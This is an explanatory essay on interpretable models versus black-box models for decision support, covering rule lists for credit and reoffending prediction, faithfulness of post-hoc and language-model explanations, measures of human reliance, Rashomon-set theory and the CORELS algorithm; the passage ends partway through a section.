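# Interpretable models versus black boxes for decision support, and whether rule-based explanations help people judge language-model answers

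## Interpretable models, black boxes and calibrated trust

Decision support is the use of a computer model to advise a person who makes the final decision. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of falling ill, and courts in the United States to estimate whether the police will arrest a defendant again. Some of these models are simple enough to fit on an index card. Others involve too many calculations for anyone to follow, or belong to a company that keeps them secret. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a question, now also give this kind of advice, usually with reasons.

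Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that consequential decisions should be based on models a person can read. A common objection is that this reduces accuracy. Other researchers study whether showing an explanation beside a model's answer, such as a few if-then rules, helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Writers on both subjects use "explanation" and "trust" in more than one sense, so a claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

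### One loan, two models

For a 2018 challenge in explainable machine learning, the credit-scoring company FICO supplied the credit histories of 10,459 people. Each history has 23 numerical entries, and the task is to predict whether the person is a good or a bad repayment risk. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) prints a model that won the challenge. Written as a list, it has three lines:

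1. If the applicant has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70 (higher is better) and a revolving balance of at most 63% of the credit limit, predict good.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of at least 76 and a revolving balance of at most 78% of the limit, predict good.
3. Otherwise, predict bad.

An applicant might have 18 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 74 and a balance at 40% of the limit. The applicant fails line 1 on the number of accounts and line 2 on the risk estimate, by two points, so the model predicts "bad". A loan officer can work this out in seconds, and can also see that five more satisfactory accounts would have reversed the prediction and that no line uses income.

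A rule set is a collection of if-then statements that together give a prediction. In a rule list, the statements have an order, and the first one that fits the case decides the prediction. Both are interpretable models, which means they are simple enough in form that a person can follow how they reach each output. There is no agreed limit on how complex an interpretable model can be. Rudin thinks there cannot be one, because what counts as readable depends on the field. For tables of data like FICO's, she suggests keeping the number of terms small, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A loan officer could inspect a 200-line list just as fully as the list above, but would find it far less useful.

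A random forest trained on the same data would assess the same applicant by combining the outputs of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. This makes the forest a black box, which Rudin defines as a model whose calculation is too complicated for a person to follow or is kept secret by its owner. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, is a black box only because it is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it.

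Suppose the forest also predicts bad. The officer has a prediction but no reasons for it, so the bank adds a second program. It varies the applicant's figures, records how the forest's output changes, fits a simple model to those records and reports that the risk estimate of 74 counted most against the applicant. This report is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output given after the fact by a separate method or by the model itself. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that such an account loses information but may be easier to understand than a full view of a model's inner workings.

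A post-hoc explanation can also be a rule, such as "with fewer than 23 accounts and a risk estimate below 76, the forest predicts bad." On the officer's screen, this looks much like a line of the rule list. But the rule list calculates its predictions from its rules, while this rule only describes the forest's predictions, and the forest may predict something else in the next case that meets the same conditions.

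Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A rule list is its own explanation, so it is completely faithful. A post-hoc explanation can match the model's outputs and still be unfaithful. In Rudin's example, a black box predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Race correlates with both inputs in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions but would explain them incorrectly.

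### Why the model gave the output, and why the output is right

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not answer a loan officer's question. An officer who asks "Why did the model predict bad?" may want to know which inputs, rule and threshold produced the prediction, or may want reasons to believe that this applicant really is a bad risk. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system made it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Saying that stopping was lawful and safe justifies the stop but does not explain how the car got from camera input to braking.

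According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, many early expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) explained their conclusions by putting their rules into words. Users found this inadequate, and developers began to add arguments for the conclusions. The FICO list also lacks such arguments. Line 2 shows that a person with few accounts needs a risk estimate of 76, but not why 76 is a sensible figure. The rule came from a search for whatever fitted past repayments. The argument that a thin credit record calls for stronger evidence from elsewhere may be sound, but it played no part in producing the rule.

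When a language model gives reasons for an answer, it usually offers a justification rather than an account of how it produced the answer. Sarkar (2024) explains why in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. The model generates its answer by predicting one fragment of text after another. When asked for reasons, it repeats the process to produce text that fits the request. It has no record of the weights, training data or internal activity behind the answer, so it cannot report on them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it does not give the model that record. The stated reasons could still match the actual cause of the answer, but nothing in the process ensures that they do.

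Some models generate a long working-out, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can influence the answer without describing how the model reached it, and in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) caution against treating traces as faithful. Many readers still take the trace for a record of where the answer came from, which Palod and colleagues call a provenance explanation. It has a better claim to be one than reasons produced afterwards, because it feeds into the answer.

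Justifications can still be useful. Sarkar gives the example of a system that turns a request in plain English into a spreadsheet formula. The user needs to know what the formula does, and would gain little from learning how the network generated it. The same is true of a loan officer who asks a language model whether an applicant meets the bank's policy. If the answer cites the policy's rule on revolving debt, the officer can look up the rule and the applicant's balance without knowing how the model produced the answer.

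A justification can persuade readers without giving them anything to check. Researchers use plausibility for how convincing an explanation sounds, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) built plausible explanations that could not be faithful, because the AI they claimed to explain did not exist. They told participants that this AI had predicted which songs came first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. For each song, they picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT explain why it pointed to a winner or a loser.

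### Measuring the model

Accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are right. It treats every prediction as a yes or no, but many models give a score, and a bank may care mostly about whether the scores put applicants in the right order. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures that. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person who repaid a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. If two people repaid, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two defaulted, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair someone who repaid with someone who defaulted. The model has the order right in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

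### Measuring the person

A model's good score does not show how people will use it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), trust involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while reliance means acting on that party's advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by questionnaire, and reliance is behaviour, which they can observe. Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "appropriate reliance" only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

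Several common measures miss that difference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two, both of which can rise when the advice is bad. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the model's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the model's answer. For example, an officer who puts the risk of default at 10%, sees the model's 30% and settles on 20% has a weight of one half.

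An example shows what better measures detect. A model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about loan applicants and gets 70 right. Officer A accepts every answer. Officer B accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Officer C is so wary that he accepts only five answers, all of them right.

| Officer | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | False trust | Discrimination | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
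|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 30% | 0 points | 70 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 14% | 52 points | 80 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0% | 7 points | 35 |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judged correct. It is 30 out of 100 for A and 10 out of 70 for B. C scores best on this measure, but does so by rejecting 65 correct answers. Palod and colleagues warn of the same problem with a user who judges every answer to be wrong. False trust also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model got 90 answers right, A's false trust would fall to 10%, even though A would still accept every answer.

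Discrimination avoids both problems. It is the rate at which a user accepts right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. User B accepts 86% of the right answers (60 of 70) and 33% of the wrong ones (10 of 30), a difference of about 52 points. User A accepts every answer, so A's discrimination is zero.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, define error recovery as the share of the model's errors for which the person both rejects the output and reaches the correct answer. B recovers from 20 of 30 errors. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With five options, a user can reject the model's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one, so error recovery may be well below the rejection rate.

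These figures don't show what the officers would have decided without a model. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision first, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision. Casolin and colleagues set out the eight possible patterns, since the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Suppose B was right at first in 24 of the 30 cases where the model was wrong, and kept to the right decision in 20. B then switched to the wrong decision in four cases after seeing the advice. In the other six, B was already wrong and the model agreed, but a simple count of overreliance would include all ten. Suppose also that B was wrong at first in 20 of the 70 cases where the model was right, and switched to the right decision in 10. Of the 100 cases, B would have got 74 right alone and gets 80 right with the model, while the model alone gets 70 right.

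### Confidence

A user can estimate the probability that each answer is right instead of just judging it right or wrong. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated user rates at 80% are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) sort the ratings into bands of equal width and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more ratings, to get an error score that is zero when calibration is perfect.

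Officer D rates all 100 answers at 70%. Since 70 are right, the calibration error is zero, but D's ratings give no way to tell which 30 to reject. Steyvers and colleagues also compute AUC for users, which is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. D's ratings are all tied, and a tie usually counts as half, so D's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If D accepts every answer that seems more likely right than wrong, D accepts all 100, just as A does.

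The reverse is possible too. Officer E rates every right answer at 99% and every wrong one at 95%. The ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, but Officer E's average confidence is about 98% in a model that is right 70% of the time. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a paper on how people judge their own performance, distinguish bias, the overall level of confidence, from sensitivity, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity matters most to an officer deciding a single application, while calibration matters more for deciding how much checking the model's output needs overall.

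### Why reported trust is not a measure of success

Studies of explanations often ask participants how far they trust the system, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. If a bank rewrites its explanations, A's rating might rise from 4 to 5 while A still accepts all 30 wrong answers. B, who has caught some of the mistakes, might give a 3 and make better decisions. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or have to use one they distrust, so a rating is a poor guide even to behaviour.

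Spillner and colleagues take up the idea that trust is warranted only if the system can do what the user expects of it. They add that if the system gets worse and the user's trust stays the same, the trust was not warranted. Whether an explanation should raise trust therefore depends on how often the model is right. An officer who overrules half the advice of a model that is right 99 times in 100 should trust it more, but an explanation that persuades the same officer to trust a model that is right only half the time does harm.

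## The theoretical case for interpretable models, and the case against

Rudin argues for interpretable models partly because a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box. If it matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model, and a bank, for example, could use it and discard the black box. A partial match misdescribes the black box for some applicants, and the bank may not know which ones.

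Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. She concludes that users cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

### What 90% agreement means

Agreement with the black box also reveals little about whether the explanation is right about the applicants. Suppose a black box sorts 100 applicants into good and bad risks and gets 90 right. A set of rules meant to explain it gives the same prediction for 90 of the 100. How accurate the rules are depends on where the ten disagreements fall:

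- If all ten fall on applicants the black box got right, the rules are right about only 80.
- If all ten fall on applicants the black box got wrong, the rules are right about all 100, because with two options, disagreeing with a wrong prediction gives the right one.
- If they fall evenly, nine are on right predictions and one is on a wrong one, so the rules are right about 82.

In general, if the black box has accuracy *a* and the rules agree with it at rate *g*, both above one half, the accuracy of the rules lies between *a* + *g* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *g*|. At the top of the range, the bank should drop the black box and use the rules. At the bottom, the rules are less accurate than the black box and also describe it imperfectly.

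For a single decision, the problem is smaller than Rudin's 10% suggests. An officer who sees both predictions can tell when they differ and ignore the rules in those cases. But the officer cannot tell whether two matching predictions have the same basis, which was the trouble in Rudin's example about race.

Researchers can measure how much of a model an explanation captures. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) add up the effects that an explanation assigns to the inputs and check how well the total reproduces the model's output on new data. The best explanation method depended on whether the inputs were related to one another, as the entries in a credit history usually are. Selbæk and Hammer also tested existing measures of explanation quality by deliberately damaging explanations, and some measures scored the damaged version higher.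 An explanation can therefore be informative about a black box, but a good score on a standard measure is weak evidence that it is.

### Hidden errors and the assumed trade-off

Rudin also argues that complicated models make mistakes harder to notice. COMPAS, which scores the risk of re-arrest, needs more than 130 inputs. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of surveys with three entries. This is an argument for models with few inputs, since a black box with three inputs would benefit just as much.

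Readability itself helps people catch other errors. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of machine, not the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but grants that a post-hoc explanation would have too. Readability also helps people add information that the model lacks. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A loan officer using the FICO rule list can see that it ignores income, and so knows that the prediction does not already reflect a recent pay rise.

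Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. If they were much less accurate, the arguments above would not settle the matter. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it. She adds that such comparisons usually hold the data fixed, whereas analysts who understand a model can improve the data. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, with some records dating from the 1890s, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Correcting the data after reading the models' results improved performance by more than any choice of algorithm.

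Her claim applies to tables of meaningful inputs, and she accepts that some applications might require a black box, though she has not encountered one. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would require the seller of a black box to show that its complexity is justified.

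### The Rashomon set

Rudin's argument for expecting an accurate simple model to exist relies on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

The formal definition starts with a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees with up to four levels. Let *L*(*f*) be the error of model *f* on the training data, and let *f*\* be the model in the class with the lowest error. For a small margin θ, the Rashomon set is

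*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }.

If the best tree gets 28% of past applicants wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 29% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in the set. Two trees in the set may use different inputs and disagree about a particular applicant.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out when such a set must contain a simple model. They compare a complex class, such as all linear models, with a simpler class inside it, such as scoring systems, which add up a few small whole-number points. In one version of the argument, the simple class is a random draw from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a draw of 526 gives at least a 99% probability that the lowest training error in the draw will be close to the lowest error any of the complex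 models could achieve on new cases. If only 0.1% are good, the draw must include 5,156 models.

Nobody chooses interpretable models at random, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the draw with two conditions:

1. Every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it, where distance measures how much their outputs differ.
2. Error changes smoothly, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in error by at most *K* × δ, for some fixed number *K*.

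If *K* is 1 and δ is 0.01, the error of the best complex model's simple neighbour is at most 0.01 higher than that of the complex model, which puts the neighbour in the Rashomon set for θ = 0.01. A larger Rashomon set has room for more separate neighbourhoods, each with a simple model, so it contains a greater number of accurate simple models.

The first condition, that a simple model can closely imitate every good complex one, is already close to the conclusion. The second condition fails for some common measures, including the share of wrong predictions, because a tiny change in a score can change a prediction from "good" to "bad". Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data. The random-draw version depends on errors across the whole population, which no analyst can observe.

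They suggest running several standard algorithms as an indirect test. If all of them reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. They also tried increasingly complex model classes on 52 public data sets. In every data set, the error fell at first and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio began to shrink. Beyond that point, making the class more complex added many models but hardly improved accuracy.

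### Why noise favours simple models

Later work tries to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. An outcome is noisy if people with identical records can have different outcomes. Two borrowers may have the same 23 entries in their credit histories, but one may then lose a job and default. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain how this kind of noise can lead to simple models in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*.

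Noise in recorded outcomes makes a model's measured error more variable. If each wrong prediction counts as 1 and each right one as 0, a model that is wrong 10% of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance reverses 20% of the recorded outcomes, the same model appears wrong 26% of the time and the variance rises to 0.19. Higher variance allows a bigger gap between performance on the training data and on new cases. An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the gap and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in a simpler class is good, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. Among so many good models, there may be an even simpler one.

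The evidence for these steps is uneven. There are proofs that noise increases variance, and that shallower trees have higher Rashomon ratios under certain assumptions. The evidence that noise enlarges the Rashomon set is mostly experimental, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. In its experiments, reversing up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets increased the number of good trees on average.

The argument also depends on the amount of data, because the part of the gap due to variance in the formula shrinks as the number of cases grows. A bank with 10,000 noisy records may be unable to learn a complicated pattern reliably, while a bank with 100 million could learn the same pattern despite the noise. Noise therefore makes an accurate simple model more likely but does not guarantee one.

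Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this theory to answer Breiman, who believed that accuracy generally requires complex models. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading the trees his own 1984 algorithm produced. That algorithm chose splits by rule of thumb, and modern computers can search for much better trees. She also thinks he mainly meant linear models when he wrote of simple ones. A linear model must change the predicted risk of re-arrest by the same amount for every year of age, whereas an additive model, which sums one readable curve per input, can let the risk fall through early adulthood and then level off.

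### Where the theory does not apply

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems in which simple models can represent the patterns well enough. Recognising objects in photographs is different because the same picture always has the same correct label, such as "chair". She groups language with object recognition and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields.

The two limits are separate, because predicting from a scan whether a patient will fall ill within five years is a noisy problem, but a short list of rules about individual pixels would still be useless. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, share Rudin's preference for interpretable models but acknowledge that simple scoring systems may be too inaccurate for complex data. For images and genetic data they look to other designs. One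 of these, which Rudin also describes, classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and is about as accurate as the network it was built from. A person can see which parts matched, but a neural network still computes the similarity.

The absence of noise also explains why imitating a black box can be harder than replacing it. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines every label without noise. A trained black box produces labels of this kind. A short rule list may therefore predict repayment as well as a random forest does but still describe the forest poorly.

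The question of whether a bank's written policy allows a particular loan has a fixed answer, at least if the policy is clear. The theory gives no reason to expect that a few rules could replace a language model that answers such questions, or faithfully describe how the model answers them.

Even on tabular data, an interpretable model that is slightly less accurate on average may make most of its extra errors on the hard cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares interpretable rules with a black box for deciding whether to use donated kidneys. The rules were almost as accurate as the black box where the decision was fairly certain, and most of their extra errors came from less certain cases.

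### Accuracy before explanation

A common objection to Rudin is that results matter more than reasons. Suppose a black box misses 10 cancers in 1,000 patients and a readable model misses 15. A hospital that chose the readable model would miss five more cancers so that its staff could follow the calculation. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show they help. The philosopher Alex London has argued for putting accuracy before explanation in medicine, and McCoy and colleagues have argued that trials can validate a medical black box.

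Philosophers have a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, which holds that people may justifiably believe an algorithm's results if the algorithm is right most of the time, whether or not they understand it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend a similar position in astronomy, where algorithms turn sparse radio signals into pictures of black holes. They argue that if scientists can establish reliability there, it should be possible in many easier settings. But they would trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results.

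Lending often lacks such checks, because a bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid but not whether the people it turned down would have. Medical trials provide better evidence, though only for conditions like those in the trial. Rudin warns that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital changes its X-ray equipment. With a readable model, staff can at least check which inputs the change affects. Readable models need trials too, since a sensible-looking rule can still harm patients.

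The two sides disagree less about principle than this exchange suggests. Rudin's proposed rule applies only when an interpretable model is equally accurate, so it would not force the hospital to miss five cancers. A successful trial of a black box gives no reason to prefer it to an interpretable model that does as well. In practice, the two sides disagree about how often there is a real gap in accuracy, which theory cannot settle.

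### Whether an unfaithful explanation can help

Babic and colleagues make a different argument against post-hoc explanations in health care. They call such explanations "fool's gold" because the rationalisations give doctors only a false sense of understanding, according to Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that people rely on imperfect explanations all the time. A specialist's stated reasons often do not match the mental process that led to a diagnosis, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Even an approximate explanation gives a doctor some understanding of a system if it lets the doctor predict how the output will change when the inputs change. They also cite an experiment in which highlighted X-ray images helped radiologists follow correct advice and overrule wrong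 advice. They concede that explanations can encourage overreliance, but point out that human explanations can too.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise argues for testing and refining post-hoc methods instead of abandoning them. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives the idea a mathematical form by extending the Rashomon set from models to explanations. Its theorems imply that no single explanation is robust everywhere, but that the closer an explanation is to the truth, the closer a model guided by it gets to the best possible model.

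These replies work best when the explanation is for an expert who wants to judge the advice, and less well when someone will act on the stated reason. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about their own role, so finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, an applicant who is told that a high balance caused a refusal may pay it down and be refused again, because the black box's decision depended on something else.

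The comparison with human experts also assumes that whoever supplies the explanation wants it to be accurate, and a lender facing a complaint may not. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that many different explanations can fit the same prediction, so the provider can choose a convenient one without anyone detecting it. A lender that uses a rule list can choose the list, but not which of its rules produced a decision.

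### The costs of a readable model

Interpretable models take more work to build. Rudin accepts that finding a good one can be a hard computing problem, that someone has to know the field well enough to decide what counts as readable, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. She replies that in high-stakes decisions, the analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. This argument is persuasive for a national court system, but a small hospital may have to choose between buying a black box and having no model.

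Computing time is the smaller problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that a method for building very small, optimised trees took up to 100 times as long as the ordinary method. That may still be quick, and Rudin reports that good sparse trees now take seconds or minutes to find, even on large data sets.

Incentives are harder to change. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but would struggle to do so for three rules that anyone can copy. The company also doesn't bear the harm to people who spend extra years in prison because its score was wrong. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then make public.

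A public model is easier to game. An applicant who knows that the FICO list has a cut-off at 63% of the credit limit can pay down a balance from 64% and change the prediction while barely changing the risk. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvements, so that people who try to raise it become better borrowers. Sharp thresholds make such a score difficult to design. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that small changes to the inputs can greatly increase the error of a typical short rule list. If each rule tests a single yes-or-no fact, changing one fact per person can be enough to cause this increase.

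Hsu and colleagues propose keeping other models from the Rashomon set in reserve and switching when someone exploits the current one. But each additional model an organisation discloses reveals more about the people in the training data. A single small decision tree reveals little, because its few branches can store little information about them.

### Readable does not mean causal

People who can read a model may mistake its predictive rules for causal ones. Five additional satisfactory accounts would have reversed the FICO list's prediction for one applicant, but that does not mean opening five accounts would make the applicant more likely to repay. People with many such accounts may repay more often because they have had steady incomes for years, which opening new accounts would not provide.

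Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, explains why changing only one input can give the wrong answer to a "what if" question. Opening accounts might also change the applicant's external risk estimate, which is another input to the list. If an officer changes the number of accounts but not the estimate, the result may describe an applicant who would never exist. Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a diagram of which variables affect which others, fitting a readable model for each variable that has causes in the diagram, and passing the effects of a change through these models. The method requires a correct diagram, and in practice nobody can confirm that a diagram is correct.

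The Rashomon effect makes the problem worse. If one accurate model relies on the number of accounts and another relies on the age of the oldest account, we cannot tell from accuracy alone which feature matters, or whether either does. Breiman used this point against statisticians who treated a well-fitting model as a description of nature. Rudin agrees with him and recommends studying causes with methods that do not depend on any single model. She thinks the reason to read a model is to learn how it makes its predictions, which is useful even when the model reveals nothing about causes.

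## How rule lists, trees and scoring systems are learned

Older algorithms for learning simple models often miss the best one. Newer algorithms search more thoroughly, and some can prove that no better model of the same form exists for the training data.

### Why greedy methods miss good small trees

Breiman's 1984 method, CART, grows a tree from the top down. It tries every yes-or-no question about the inputs, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeats this in each branch. It then prunes branches that contribute little. Computer scientists call this way of growing a tree greedy because each step takes the question that looks best at that moment. Greedy methods never go back to replace a bad early question, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field.

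Ten invented borrowers show how this goes wrong:

| Borrower | Missed a payment | High balance | New account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | default |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | default |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | default |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | default |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | default |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | default |
| 7 | no | no | yes | repaid |
| 8 | no | no | no | repaid |
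| 9 | no | no | no | repaid |
| 10 | no | no | no | repaid |

CART picks the question with the lowest Gini impurity, which is the chance that two random draws from the same branch have different outcomes, averaged over the branches according to their size. The question about new accounts scores 0.32 and the other two score 0.34 each, so CART starts with new accounts. This split puts borrower 7, who repaid, with five defaulters, and borrower 1, who defaulted, with three people who repaid. More questions can separate them, but the finished tree has five leaves, or end points. A tree that starts with missed payments needs only three. It predicts default for anyone who missed a payment, default for anyone else with a high balance, and repayment for the rest.

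In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, CART produced a 16-leaf tree for a standard artificial data set called Monk 2, and the tree was right on 69.4% of the test cases. An optimal method produced a nine-leaf tree that was right on 73.2%. The typical difference is smaller. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were one or two percentage points more accurate on average, and up to ten points on some data sets.

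Earlier studies disagreed about whether the advantage of optimal trees carries over to new cases. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) found that optimal trees are on average both smaller and more accurate than greedy ones when analysts tune settings such as the size limit. It found no support for the common suspicions that this advantage fades as data sets grow or that optimal trees are more prone to overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data).

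A gap of one or two points may not matter much to a bank, but a bank that uses CART cannot tell how large its gap is. If a small tree performs badly, the problem may be too complicated for small trees, or CART may have missed a good one. In the second case, the bank would adopt a black box it did not need.

### Rule lists and branch and bound

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, remove this doubt for rule lists with an algorithm called CORELS. It looks for the list *d* with the lowest value of

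*R*(*d*) = *ℓ*(*d*) + λ*K*,

where *ℓ*(*d*) is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty that the analyst chooses. The final "otherwise" line does not count as a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases.

CORELS starts from a set of candidate conditions. A rule covers the cases that fit it and no earlier rule, and it predicts the more common outcome among them. For the ten borrowers, the candidates might be "missed a payment", "high balance" and "new account", with λ at 0.05, so that the penalty for a rule is half the penalty for a mistake. These three conditions make 16 possible lists, counting different orders separately, and a computer could check them all. With 122 candidates, there are about 211 million lists of exactly four rules.

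Branch and bound avoids checking most of them. Suppose CORELS has fixed the first few rules of a list. It counts the mistakes on the cases those rules cover and adds the penalty for the rules:

*b* = mistakes on covered cases ÷ all cases + λ*K*.

No continuation of the list can score below *b*, because each added rule brings another penalty and applies only to cases the earlier rules don't cover, so it cannot correct their mistakes. If *b* is no lower than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the partial list and every list that begins with it.

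For the ten borrowers, the search needs to score only six lists:

| Rules so far | Mistakes on covered cases | Lower bound | Mistakes if the list ends here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Missed payment | 0 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.35 |
| High balance | 0 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.35 |
| New account | 1 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment, then high balance | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Missed payment, then new account | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

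After the single rules, "new account" has the best score, and a greedy method would build on it. CORELS instead continues from "missed payment", which has a lower bound, and finds a two-rule list with a score of 0.10. It can then rule out everything else:

- Every list that starts with "new account" scores at least 0.15, because that rule has already got borrower 7 wrong. CORELS discards all four continuations without looking at them.
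- Every longer list that starts with "high balance" needs a second rule, so it scores at least 0.10 and cannot beat the best list.
- Adding a third rule to either of the two-rule lists gives a score of at least 0.15.

No candidates remain, so the list "missed payment, then high balance" is optimal.

To shorten its search, CORELS also discards any list containing a rule that covers less than a share λ of the data, since deleting that rule would improve the score. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it extends only the more accurate one.

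CORELS usually takes much longer to prove that a list is the best than to find it. On records of New York police searches, with 46 candidate rules and λ at 0.01, it found the best list in about a hundredth of a second and took 70 seconds to prove that it was the best. With λ at 0.0025, which allows longer lists, it took about a minute to find the list and 27 minutes to finish the proof.

The proof covers only the training data and the chosen candidates and penalty. If the bank's candidates include "balance above 60%" but not "balance above 70%", CORELS can't find a list that uses 70%, even if that list would be better.

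### Predicting reoffending with three rules

Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, for whom the court had a COMPAS score. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. They split the data into ten parts and trained ten times, each time testing on a different part. Seven of the ten runs gave this list or an equivalent one:

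1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

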